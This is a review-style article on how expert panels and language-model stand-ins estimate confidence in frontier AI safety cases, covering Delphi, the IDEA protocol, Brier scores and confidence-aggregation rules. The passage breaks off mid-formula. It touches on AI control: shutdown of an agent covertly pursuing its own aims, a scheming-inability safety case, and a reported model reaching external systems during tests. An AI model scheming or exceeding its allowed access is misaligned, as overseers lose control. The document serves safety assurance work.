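# Expert panels and language models for setting confidence in frontier AI safety cases

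## Safety cases, confidence and calibration

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965, and fields from car-making to health care have since followed (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Since 2024 the practice has spread to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks.

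A safety case usually concludes with an unqualified claim, such as that deploying the system poses no unacceptable risk. An executive or regulator who has to act on that claim also needs to know how confident to be in it. Several research groups propose estimating this confidence by having a panel of experts state probabilities under a fixed procedure, and some have replaced the experts with instances of a language model.

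### From top claim to defeater

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) sets out a template argument about cyber misuse that later work on confidence has used as its example. It is an inability argument, in which the developer claims that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm, even without safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) had outlined the general form a month earlier. In that form, the developer names certain dangerous capabilities as red lines and gives evidence that the system does not cross them.

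The top claim in the cyber template is that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. It rests on the sub-claims that the system would not uplift attackers who use conventional methods and that it poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, meaning AI-enabled attacks unlike any yet known.

Uplift is the increase in the number, success or impact of attacks that comes from access to an AI system. Goemans and colleagues use the word more narrowly. In their template, a model uplifts a technical non-expert if it raises that person's performance to the level of a more skilled attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice" or above. By this definition, a tool that lets the same criminals send ten times as many phishing messages, each no better than before, gives no uplift. Goemans and colleagues call for a framework that would also count larger and more frequent attacks. Anyone who asks experts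 to quantify uplift has to specify which meaning applies.

For conventional attacks, a developer can test the model on hacking exercises and record its score. Developers cannot write exercises for attacks nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks the template relies on monitoring after release and taking the system offline if one appears. This works only in some contexts, because a developer cannot recall a model once others have copies of it.

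Goemans and colleagues attached their evidence on monitoring and shutdown directly to the claim about novel attacks. Feakins and colleagues object that an argument should link a claim to its evidence and explain why the evidence supports it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, had already given a hypothetical example of such an argument. In it, the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline, and no AI-enabled novel attack does more than $1 billion of harm in seven days. The seven days are divided into detection, revision of the safety case and shutdown. The shutdown claim is that the system will go offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

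That is a leaf claim, meaning that it rests directly on evidence rather than on further claims. The evidence is a successful test of the company's emergency protocol, together with an assumption that the test resembles real conditions. A defeater is a specific doubt that, if it holds, undermines a claim or its evidence. As a defeater for this claim, Barrett and colleagues imagine evidence that the company would not follow its protocol under pressure. Goemans and colleagues had raised much the same worry in general terms, noting that developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down or withdraw it from the market.

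Defeaters can challenge a claim, the evidence for it, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. A rebutting defeater counts directly against the claim, as proof that the company once kept a dangerous system running would count against the shutdown claim. An undermining defeater weakens the evidence, as a gap in the test logs would. An undercutting defeater leaves the evidence intact but invalidates the inference from it, as when the test went perfectly but everyone involved knew it was a test.

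The leaf claim is also ambiguous about when its time limit starts. Read literally, the limit runs from when the system becomes unsafe, whether or not anyone has noticed. But the neighbouring claims allow separate time for detection and revision, so it is more sensible to count from when the developer's review finds that the top claim no longer holds. An expert who takes the literal reading will probably give a lower figure, so two experts may appear to disagree about the company when they have only interpreted the claim differently.

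In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) wrote a safety case for a fictional robotics company that would suspend its AI coding agent if it confirmed that the agent was covertly pursuing its own aims. They ask for a live test that triggers a real alarm, times the suspension, and records how often the alarm fires when nothing is wrong. Such a test can show how quickly the company can suspend the agent, but not whether executives will give the order when doing so means losing a product. An assessor has to forecast what those executives will do to judge the one-day claim, which is why Barrett, Fox and colleagues chose it as an example.

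There are few precedents. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, while it strengthened safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cyber tests. The pause is some evidence that a developer will accept a setback for safety. But withdrawing a working product from paying customers is a harder decision than pausing a planned training run, which has no customers.

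### Confidence and the probability of harm

Confidence is the degree of belief that a claim is true, expressed as a probability. The cyber template does not include it. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that they treat claims as binary, as if evidence made each one wholly true, and suggest that developers might assign a probability to every claim and carry the probabilities up through the argument. Some leaf claims would need little thought. If the record of an evaluation shows that a model scored below a certain baseline, Barrett, Fox and colleagues would set the probability of that claim at 1. The shutdown claim, however, requires someone to make a judgement.

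A claim may also contain its own probability. The top claim for the fictional robotics company is that its coding agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months, where a single death counts as unacceptable. An assessor might be 80% confident in that claim. The 1 in 10,000 is about the agent and its surroundings, and the 80% is about how far the assessor believes the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method for building and examining safety cases that both of Barrett's teams use, treats confidence in such a claim as uncertainty about the probability it contains, caused by lack of knowledge.

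Barrett, Fox and colleagues explain the distinction with a weather forecaster who announces that tomorrow will be sunny all day. Suppose one in twenty of her past forecasts of all-day sun was wrong. If her record is a guide to the future, a listener can have 95% confidence in the announcement. The 95% describes the reliability of her forecasting method and is not part of the forecast, which is only that it will be sunny. If she had announced a 70% chance of sun, a listener could still ask how much confidence to place in that 70% figure.

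The two numbers jointly determine how safe a cautious person should think the system is. Barrett and colleagues write this overall belief as a function of both and leave the function open, but elementary probability gives it a simple form. Let *c* be confidence in the claim, *h* the probability of harm if the claim is true, and *q* the probability of harm if it is false. The overall probability of harm is then

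*c* × *h* + (1 − *c*) × *q*.

If a developer is 95% confident that the probability of harm is 1 in 10,000, but the probability would be 1 in 100 if its argument were wrong, the overall probability is about 6 in 10,000. That is six times the claimed figure, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. Strengthening the claim to 1 in a million, with the same confidence, would only reduce the total to about 5 in 10,000. A developer can therefore make a very strong claim with less confidence or a weaker claim that it can defend better, and a reader who sees only the claim cannot tell which option gives the safer system.

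Barrett and colleagues first treat confidence as belief in the claim, but then describe a confidence of zero as no chance that the argument adequately supports the claim. These two meanings can give different values because a bad argument can have a true conclusion, so the organisers of a panel have to tell its members which one to use.

Many safety engineers prefer not to put numbers on belief at all. Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) contrasts these methods with qualitative ones, in which experts debate defeaters and each defeater either refutes its target or leaves it unchanged. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposal for recording doubts and the reasons for them, warns that people can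 manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers found no analysis of how much confidence the argument's claims required. They graded the strength of the evidence in words, on a scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, rather than giving point estimates, because the probabilities they would have had to supply were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

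### Why the figures come from judgement

The weather forecaster's 95% came from counting, but frontier AI offers little to count. Goemans and colleagues wrote in November 2024 that no release of a large language model had yet led to a novel cyberattack, and incidents since then, such as the one at OpenAI, are too few and too different from one another to give a rate for the next model. There is even less to count for the shutdown claim, which is tested only when a deployed system turns out to be unsafe. Engineers in older fields also have standards, such as ISO 26262 for vehicle electronics and DO-178C for aircraft software, that set out how much assurance work a given level of risk requires. No equivalent existed for frontier AI when Barrett, Fox and colleagues wrote.

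Structured expert elicitation, which appears in the literature on forecasting, uses fixed procedures to obtain and combine experts' numerical judgements. In one such procedure, the Delphi method, each expert gives an estimate, sees an anonymous summary of the panel's answers, and may revise the estimate in further rounds. The panel can consist of people or, as in the work of Barrett, Fox and colleagues, of instances of a language model that each play an expert.

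### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

A panel will always return a number, whether or not the number is any good. Forecasters judge probabilities mainly by their calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, about nine in ten of the events to which a well-calibrated expert gives 90% will happen. Resolution is how well a forecaster's probabilities separate the events that occur from those that do not.

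The Brier score is sensitive to both. It is the mean squared error of the probabilities, which is the average over all events of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Suppose that 40 of 100 events occur. One forecaster says 40% every time. Another says 90% for 40 of the events, of which 32 occur, and 10% for the other 60, of which 8 occur.

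| Forecaster | Stated probability | Events | Occurred | Observed frequency | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 100 | 40 | 40% | 24.0 |
| Second | 90% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 6.8 |
| Second | 10% | 60 | 8 | 13% | 7.0 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated and scores 24.0 / 100 = 0.24. The second is less well calibrated, since her 90% forecasts should have been 80% and her 10% forecasts about 13%, but her score of 13.8 / 100 = 0.138 is lower and much better. She scores better because her forecasts give a good idea of which events to expect, while his give no indication.

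For forecasts in groups like these, the Brier score equals the calibration error, minus the resolution, plus a term that depends only on how common the events are (here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24). His score is 0 − 0 + 0.24, and hers is 0.005 − 0.107 + 0.24. She loses very little through poor calibration and gains far more through resolution. Good calibration on its own is therefore a weak recommendation for a panel. A panel that gave every doubt in a safety case the same probability might match the overall frequency exactly and still not help a developer decide which doubt to work on first.

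The score also rewards experts for stating what they believe. If an event has true probability *p* and an expert states *f*, her expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *f* equals *p*. But the score barely penalizes large relative errors at very small probabilities, where safety cases most need help. If the true chance of a harm is 1 in 1,000 and an expert puts it at 1 in 10,000, she is wrong by a factor of ten, but her expected score worsens by less than 0.000001.

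All these measures also need many events with known outcomes. One expert might give 90% to the claim that executives will take a system offline within a day in an emergency, and another might give 60%. If an emergency comes and the executives comply, the first expert scores 0.01 and the second 0.16. But if the true probability was 60%, compliance was still the more likely outcome, and the better-calibrated expert got the worse score.

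## What the proposals ask panels to estimate

Some groups that want expert judgement in safety assessments ask experts how strongly they believe a claim or a doubt. Others ask them to estimate real-world quantities, such as how many criminal groups would attempt an attack if they had a certain AI model to help them.

### The proposals and their authors

In the cyber template, Goemans and colleagues treat expert opinion as one kind of evidence among several. They expect developers to consult experts when choosing which attack scenarios to assess and which kinds of test to run. They also suggest asking experts how well people of a given skill level would do on the hacking exercises, to help set the score at which a model becomes a concern. For example, if experts think that a non-expert with a search engine would solve 10% of the exercises and a cybersecurity apprentice 40%, a model that lifts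 non-experts to 40% would be a concern. Goemans and colleagues would rather measure these levels by experiment, although study volunteers may lack the motivation of real attackers. They do not specify how many experts to ask or how to combine differing answers.

Four of the template's seven authors worked at the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), and the other three at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The template therefore links the institute to the use of expert opinion as evidence, but not to panels that state probabilities under a fixed procedure. The institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* uses "elicitation" to mean drawing out an AI model's full abilities through prompts and tools, not obtaining judgements from people.

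The proposals for structured panels came from outside government. Barrett, Fox and colleagues wrote theirs in February 2025 for the AI Governance Taskforce of Arcadia Impact. None of them lists the institute as an affiliation, though they thank Benjamin Hilton, who co-wrote the template at the institute, for comments. They want a panel to estimate how likely a leaf claim is to be true given its evidence, and how likely a defeater is to survive investigation. They used language models as the experts because they had neither access to human experts nor time to engage them. They expect developers to use human experts in the near future, with or without help from models.

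SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has its panels estimate risk factors, the separate quantities in a risk model, such as the number of attackers or the chance that one step of an attack succeeds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied it in nine models of cyber risk, using a human panel and simulated experts. The cyber report's co-authors came from organisations such as Cisco, RAND and the Alan Turing Institute, and none came from a government AI safety institute. Steve Barrett and Alejandro Tlaie worked on both the Arcadia and the SaferAI projects, so the two projects' support for expert panels is not wholly independent.

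*Scalable Delphi* (2026) separately proposes language models as stand-ins for panels, mainly because human experts take so much time and money. Its example is a 1990 US Nuclear Regulatory Commission risk assessment of nuclear plants, for which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years. An AI developer that has to decide on a release within weeks could not wait for a study on that scale.

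### Belief in a claim

For a leaf claim, Barrett, Fox and colleagues ask for P(*C* | *E*), the probability of the claim *C* given the evidence *E*. This value can be high even when the evidence adds little support. The shutdown claim, for example, rests on a successful test of the emergency protocol. One expert might have given the claim 85% before she heard about the test and 88% afterwards. Her confidence is high, but nearly all of it comes from her opinion of the company. Another expert might go from 40% to 80%, ending up less confident than she does even though the test raised his confidence far more.

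Assurance 2.0 therefore weighs evidence by how much it changes belief. Two of the measures that Barrett and colleagues take from it are

log [P(*C* | *E*) / P(*C*)] and P(*C* | *E*) − P(*C*),

where P(*C*) is the probability of the claim before the evidence. The difference is 0.03 for the first expert and 0.40 for the second. To supply these figures, a panel would have to estimate each claim twice, with and without its evidence. Barrett and colleagues point out that the creators of Assurance 2.0 leave it to experts to provide the values and do not describe how they should do it. A Delphi panel would fill that gap.

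The probability of a defeater is the chance that an investigation would confirm it, and subtracting it from 1 does not give confidence in the claim. For example, if reviewers confirmed that the company once ignored its protocol, the shutdown claim would lose its support, but the executives might still comply the next time. Under Assurance 2.0, a claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, regardless of the probabilities assigned to them.

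Barrett and colleagues use the defeater probabilities to decide which doubts to investigate first. They score each doubt by adding the probability that it will hold to the gain in top-level confidence from refuting it, then dividing the sum by the effort of investigating it. All three inputs range from 0 to 1, and a developer can weight them. In a hypothetical example with equal weights, the doubt about detecting attacks in time scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38 and the doubt about executives under pressure scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85, so the developer would investigate detection first.

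The gains in confidence, 0.08 and 0.03, hardly affect these scores. A doubt that was very likely to hold but did not affect the top claim could therefore rank first. Multiplying the probability by the gain would prevent this, though it would not change the order in the example. The formula matters because the team's model panel rated most of the template's defeaters as likely, so probability alone would barely distinguish them.

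### The size of an uplift

SaferAI's panels estimate what attackers would do and achieve. Murray and colleagues build each risk model from four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that the steps of an attack succeed, and the damage from a successful attack. They first set a baseline for attackers who make little or no use of AI. The experts then estimate the factors for attackers using an AI model that has reached a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of ability. Each estimate has a most likely value and a range.

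With invented figures, suppose that 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year. An attack has three steps, which succeed with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and a successful attack costs the victim $2 million. The chance that all three steps succeed is 0.04, so the expected damage is

100 × 10 × 0.04 × $2 million = $80 million a year.

If an AI model raises the number of attempts to 15 and the probability of the last step to 0.3, the expected damage becomes

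100 × 15 × 0.06 × $2 million = $180 million a year.

The uplift is $100 million a year. Some of it comes from the extra attempts, which the cyber template's narrow definition of uplift would leave out.

Murray and colleagues fit a probability distribution to each estimate and run a Monte Carlo simulation to carry the experts' uncertainty through the calculation. The simulation draws a value for every factor, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. If the extra damage exceeds $1 billion in 300 of 10,000 runs, the estimated probability of that much harm is 3%.

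A result like this can support a safety case whose top claim contains a probability. A developer could replace the claim that deployment poses no unacceptable cyber risk with the claim that there is at most a 5% chance of more than $1 billion of extra damage in a year, and offer the simulation as evidence. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest rewriting the claim in roughly this form, and Murray and colleagues say that risk estimates can serve as evidence in a safety case.

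The developer would still need to know how confident to be in the new claim. The 3% depends on whether the scenarios cover the attacks that matter, the benchmark score reflects what the model can do for real criminals, and the experts' ranges are wide enough. A panel could estimate the probability that these conditions hold, but it would have to avoid counting the same uncertainty twice, because the simulation already includes the experts' uncertainty about the factors. For example, uncertainty about the number of attackers already widens the range of simulated damage, so an assessor who lowered her confidence because of it would be counting that uncertainty again.

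Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, mention a cleaner division, in which the claim could cover chance variation in the world, such as how many sensors fail on a mission, and the confidence could cover lack of knowledge. SaferAI's method does not separate the two, because the distributions in its simulation represent what the experts do not know.

Splitting a risk into factors also gives experts narrower questions. SaferAI's *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* reports that experts agree much more easily on such questions, but leaves open whether combining the answers loses the benefit of asking them. The studies it cites in favour of narrow questions date from the 1980s and 1990s and were not about AI.

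### The product and sum-of-doubts rules

Barrett, Fox and colleagues use two rules from Assurance 2.0 to calculate confidence in the top claim from the panel's judgments of the leaf claims. Both rules assume that the developer has already checked the argument's logic, so that the top claim must be true if all its components are.

They apply the rules to their seven-day claim, which has seven components. Three are the claims about detection, revision and shutdown, each judged on its evidence. Three more are side-claims, which state the conditions under which the evidence counts. One such condition is that the test of the protocol resembled a real emergency. The seventh component is that the three activities follow one another without delay.

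The product rule multiplies the probabilities of the components:

confidence = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

The sum-of-doubts rule defines the doubt in a component as 1 minus its probability, adds up the doubts, and subtracts the total from 1:

confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂) + … + (1 − *p*ₙ)].

Barrett and colleagues give the components illustrative probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9, whose product is 0.17. The doubts add up to 1.5, so the second rule gives a negative number, which they round up to zero.

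The product is exact if the components are independent. The sum of doubts gives a lower limit on confidence however the components are related. This limit is exact only when no two doubts can hold at once, although Barrett and colleagues write that it is exact when the doubts are independent. If the doubts overlap as much as possible, so that whatever defeats a strong component also defeats every weaker one, confidence equals the probability of the weakest component, 0.6. The same seven figures are therefore compatible with any confidence from 0 to 0.6, and a panel that judges each component separately cannot tell where in that range the answer lies.

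Barrett and colleagues then asked how confident a developer would have to be in each of the seven components to reach 95% overall, assuming equal confidence in each. The answer is the seventh root of 0.95 under the product rule and 1 − 0.05/7 under the sum-of-doubts rule, both about 99.3%. The table also shows this calculation for 50 components, and the overall confidence when confidence in each component is 95%.

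| Components that must all hold | Needed in each for 95% overall (product) | Needed in each for 95% overall (sum of doubts) | Overall if each has 95% (product) | Overall if each has 95% (sum of doubts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.27% | 99.29% | 70% | at least 65% |
| 50 | 99.90% | 99.90% | 8% | at least 0% |

With 50 components, the doubt about each can be no more than about 1 in 1,000. If the doubt about each were 1 in 100, overall confidence would fall to about 60%. An expert would have to distinguish between these two levels of doubt on questions such as whether executives will give up a profitable product. Barrett and colleagues expect such high confidence to be extremely difficult to reach even for their seven components, which are a small part of a full safety case.

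Some of this difficulty comes from the rules. Under either of them, every uncertain claim added lowers the total, so a more thorough safety case tends to score worse than a careless one. Assurance 2.0 allows assessors to correct for this by hand, which brings back the subjectivity that the calculation was meant to limit. The rules are also too strict for the seven-day claim. The argument allows one day for detection, five for revision and one for shutdown. If detection took two days and revision three, the claim about detection would be false, but the company could still meet the seven-day limit.

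SaferAI's models multiply the probabilities of an attack's steps to get the probability that the attack succeeds, so adding an uncertain step makes the system look safer. If an analyst splits a step with a 0.5 chance of success into two, and the experts give each half 0.5 as well, the calculated risk falls by half although the attack has not changed. The experts would have to give each half about 0.7 to keep the result the same. Murray and colleagues accept that the difficulty of reaching high confidence partly applies to their method too, but believe that ranges and simulation overcome it.

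### A second line of argument

The calculation changes if a developer can offer two arguments for the same claim, each sufficient on its own. For the shutdown claim, one argument might rely on the company's emergency protocol and the other on an outside authority with the power to order a shutdown. Barrett, Fox and colleagues mention independent oversight of the decision as one way to address the doubt about executives.

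The claim loses its support only if both arguments fail. If they fail independently, with doubts *d*₁ and *d*₂, confidence in the claim is 1 − *d*₁ × *d*₂. Two arguments with just under 78% confidence each are enough for 95%, since 0.224 × 0.224 is about 0.05. If each argument had seven components, each component would need about 96.4% confidence instead of the 99.3% needed with a single argument, so it could have about five times as much doubt.

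In practice the arguments would share some weaknesses. The executives and the outside authority might both rely on the company's own report of the incident, and a late or mistaken report would then defeat both arguments. If such a shared failure has a 5% chance, and confidence in each argument is still just under 78% overall, their combined confidence falls from 95% to about 92%. Improving either argument can't raise the total above 95% while the shared weakness remains. If the two always failed together, the second argument would add no confidence.

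When every component of a safety case has to hold, overlap between doubts makes confidence higher than the product rule suggests, because multiplying the probabilities counts the shared doubt several times. Overlap lowers confidence when the arguments are alternatives, since the same problem can defeat both the main argument and its backup.

The same problem arises with two pieces of evidence for one claim. Barrett and colleagues imagine a developer that looks for new types of attack in criminals' chat groups on the dark web and in warnings shared between companies' security centres. A second source adds most when its result would be surprising given the first source alone, but expected if the claim is true. Suppose evidence from the chat groups has brought confidence in a claim to 80%, and the result from the security centres had a 90% chance of appearing if the claim was true and a 30%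 chance if it was false. By Bayes' theorem, confidence rises to 92%. But if the two sources mostly repeat each other, the result might have had an 85% chance of appearing even if the claim was false, in which case confidence rises only to 81%.

To provide these figures, panel members have to estimate how likely the second result was given the first, both if the claim is true and if it is false. They cannot do this by rating each source on its own. Barrett and colleagues asked their panel an easier question, about single events and single doubts.

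### The case against a number

Graydon and Holloway (2016) doubt that any calculated confidence deserves trust. Their report for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve proposed techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables linked by conditional probabilities. Six used theories that score belief and uncertainty separately, and one used weighted averages.

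The inventors of these techniques had mostly shown a single example in which the calculation gave a plausible answer, and had assessed only two of the twelve empirically. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each example, then looked for a case, usually a variant of it, in which the technique gave an implausible answer. They found one for nine of the twelve. These counterexamples show that a plausible example is not enough to validate a technique, though they don't prove that any technique is worse than unaided judgement. Graydon and Holloway want controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone uses such figures to decide whether a critical system should enter service.

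The creators of Assurance 2.0 expected to escape this criticism for two reasons, according to Barrett, Fox and colleagues. They assign probabilities only to arguments that have already passed a check of their logic, and their rules are conservative. Checking the logic first does prevent a respectable-looking probability from hiding an argument that makes no sense, but it doesn't show whether an expert's 80% for a leaf claim should have been 50%. Conservative rules are also of limited use if they give every realistic safety case a score close to zero.

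Bloomfield and Rushby have since conceded the second point. In December 2025 they wrote that their product and sum-of-doubts rules give a very low figure for almost any top claim and take little account of how the argument is built. They no longer recommend either rule for general use, though they keep them for some kinds of step. Their new method takes account of why a claim has several subclaims. One subclaim might cover a system's behaviour by day and another its behaviour by night. Two subclaims might instead report different tests of the same behaviour, in which case confidence can rise from the subclaims to the claim they support. The 99.3% figure is still correct as arithmetic for seven components that must all hold.

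Bloomfield and Rushby still defend using numbers, though they cite disasters that support both sides. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers interpreted "fair chance" in different ways, which a percentage would have prevented. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, however, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious but unquantified concerns about rubber seals in cold weather. Bloomfield and Rushby would use numbers as a supplement, after reviewers have examined the logic and the defeaters.

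Barrett, Fox and colleagues defend the estimates more modestly. They agree that the overall figure is not reliable as an absolute value, but found that working it out can improve the safety case. To put a probability on the shutdown claim, for example, an assessor has to ask what the test of the protocol proved and what would make executives ignore it. The researchers think a detailed shared understanding between developers and regulators may be the most realistic goal. It is plausible that estimating the figure helps, but they worked on a hypothetical safety case fragment and did not compare safety cases written with and without numbers. A team could also discuss the same doubts without giving them percentages.

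Numbers are more clearly useful for comparing the effects of refuting different doubts. In the seven-day example, refuting the doubt about detection raises one component from 0.6 to 0.85, and overall confidence from 0.17 to 0.25. Refuting the doubt about executives raises another component from 0.8 to 0.9, but overall confidence only to 0.20. Under the product rule, the first change multiplies the total by 1.42 and the second by 1.13, whatever the values of the other components. The ranking can therefore be right even when the total is badly wrong. It still depends on the estimates for the two components and on how much refuting each doubt would raise them. Barrett and colleagues simply assumed those increases in this example.

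### Present use by developers and regulators

Murray and colleagues write that the leading AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, attach safeguards to each threshold, and require tests of whether models have reached it. None of this requires an estimate of how much harm would follow, so a panel on risk factors would have no formal place in the decision. Companies use expert judgement in less structured ways, such as when they choose attack scenarios or interpret test scores. Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommended that someone write guidelines for assessing confidence, which a panel on leaf claims could follow.

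The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to SaferAI's approach, since Murray and colleagues cite it for its emphasis on systematic risk modelling. They intend their method to cover the risks the code treats as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. But they take the use of expert panels from fields such as nuclear power and environmental risk assessment, not from the code.

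Murray and colleagues want regulators or developers to set numerical limits on risk, as in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Goemans and colleagues chose a limit in words, "unacceptable" risk, for their template because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical limit for frontier AI reliably, and comparing test results with one would suggest a rigour that does not exist. Murray and colleagues reply that statements in words are harder to prove wrong than numbers. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly figures do not change, the model clearly needs revision.

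## How a panel is run and its estimates combined

### Delphi, round by round

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method early in the Cold War. Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The panel had four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the experts' first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and further rounds of questionnaires narrowed the range to between 167 and 360. The highest answer fell from 100 times the lowest to about twice it, but nobody could check whether the true number lay in the final range.

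Dalkey and Helmer's *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963) gives the purpose of the Delphi method as obtaining the most reliable consensus of a group of experts. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons, then may revise the estimate after seeing an anonymous summary of the group's answers. Helmer-Hirschberg's *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967) describes a version with four questionnaires. Its summary includes the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers, and experts whose answers fall outside that range must defend or reconsider them.

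Suppose seven experts estimate how many days a developer would need to detect a new type of attack, and answer 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 20. The median is 3 and the interquartile range is 2 to 5, so the organiser asks the experts who said 1 and 20 to explain. The one who said 20 may know of attacks that went unnoticed for weeks, or she may have started counting from a different event. The others read her explanation and revise their estimates if it persuades them. After the last round the organiser reports the median, the most useful single figure for a group's opinion according to Dalkey's *Delphi*.

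Anonymity is supposed to stop experts from deferring to a senior colleague, and the written summaries keep the discussion on the question. In Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968), opinions usually converged, mostly between the first and second rounds. But experts can converge because they have learned from each other or because the minority has given in. The rule that outliers must defend their answers encourages giving in, since experts near the middle never have to defend theirs.

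In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) used questions with known answers to test whether groups became more accurate. Anonymous feedback improved accuracy more often than not, while face-to-face discussion more often reduced it. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the controlled studies in 1999 and found that Delphi groups usually did better than ordinary discussion groups and a plain average of independent estimates, but did not consistently beat other structured procedures. Many of the studies had students answer general-knowledge questions, so they are weak evidence about specialists who forecast rare events.

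In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), Sackman called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted more rigorous questionnaires to replace it. The studies that Rowe and Wright reviewed answer part of this criticism by showing that Delphi often improves on the estimates the same people would have given without it, but an improved estimate can still be too poor for a decision about releasing an AI system.

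### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol adds an open discussion to Delphi and drops its aim of consensus. It grew out of Australian government requests for better decisions on biosecurity, and its developers tested the whole protocol in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, explains how to run it.

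In the first step, Investigate, the experts clarify what the questions mean, do their own research and write down private estimates. They may consult anyone except each other. Keeping them apart protects against groupthink, in which members suppress their doubts to preserve agreement, and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. Hemming and colleagues advise organisers to hold back background data until after the first round, because people anchor even on irrelevant figures.

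SaferAI uses the IDEA protocol but does not follow this advice. Murray and colleagues give their experts as much context as possible before the first estimate, including historical rates, incident reports and similar cases. This is reasonable, because experts struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report that draws on a workshop with 22 experts. The drawback is that the first estimates may agree because everyone has read the same material.

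In the second step, Discuss, the experts see all the estimates under codenames. A facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value high or low. The discussion is meant to uncover different readings of the question and share evidence that only some of the experts have. For example, two experts might find that they interpreted the shutdown claim's one-day limit differently.

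Dalkey's results suggest that such discussions can do harm. The IDEA protocol limits this risk in its third step, Estimate, by having the experts make their final estimates privately, so nobody has to defend a change of mind in public or sign a joint figure. In the fourth step, Aggregate, the organisers combine these estimates with a formula, so the most forceful speaker cannot write the conclusion.

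Hemming and colleagues illustrate the effect with a question about the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, every expert but one gave a best guess of 0.5 or lower, but the outlier's guess was so high that the mean was 10.16. Three experts, including the outlier, revised their estimates after the discussion, and the mean fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14, so the first-round mean was too high by a factor of more than 70. Taking the median of the first-round guesses would have avoided most of that error without any discussion.

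A larger test provides stronger evidence than one example chosen for a guide. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, found that pooled judgements almost always beat those of individuals, and that the discussion and second estimate improved them further. The test concerned natural resource management, where the organisers could later learn the answers.

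### The four questions

To estimate a quantity, each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values.

The protocol asks for the limits first because people who start with a best estimate tend to anchor on it and set their limits too close. This order also makes experts think about how the value could be extreme. The word "plausible" discourages useless limits such as 0% and 100%. The last question is meant to reduce overconfidence. Hemming and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Speirs-Bridge and others in which experts were less overconfident when they chose their own level of confidence and the analyst converted the ranges to a common level afterwards.

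The conversion stretches each side of the range in proportion. If *L*, *B* and *U* are the lowest, best and highest estimates, *C* is the expert's confidence and *S* is the common level, the new limits are

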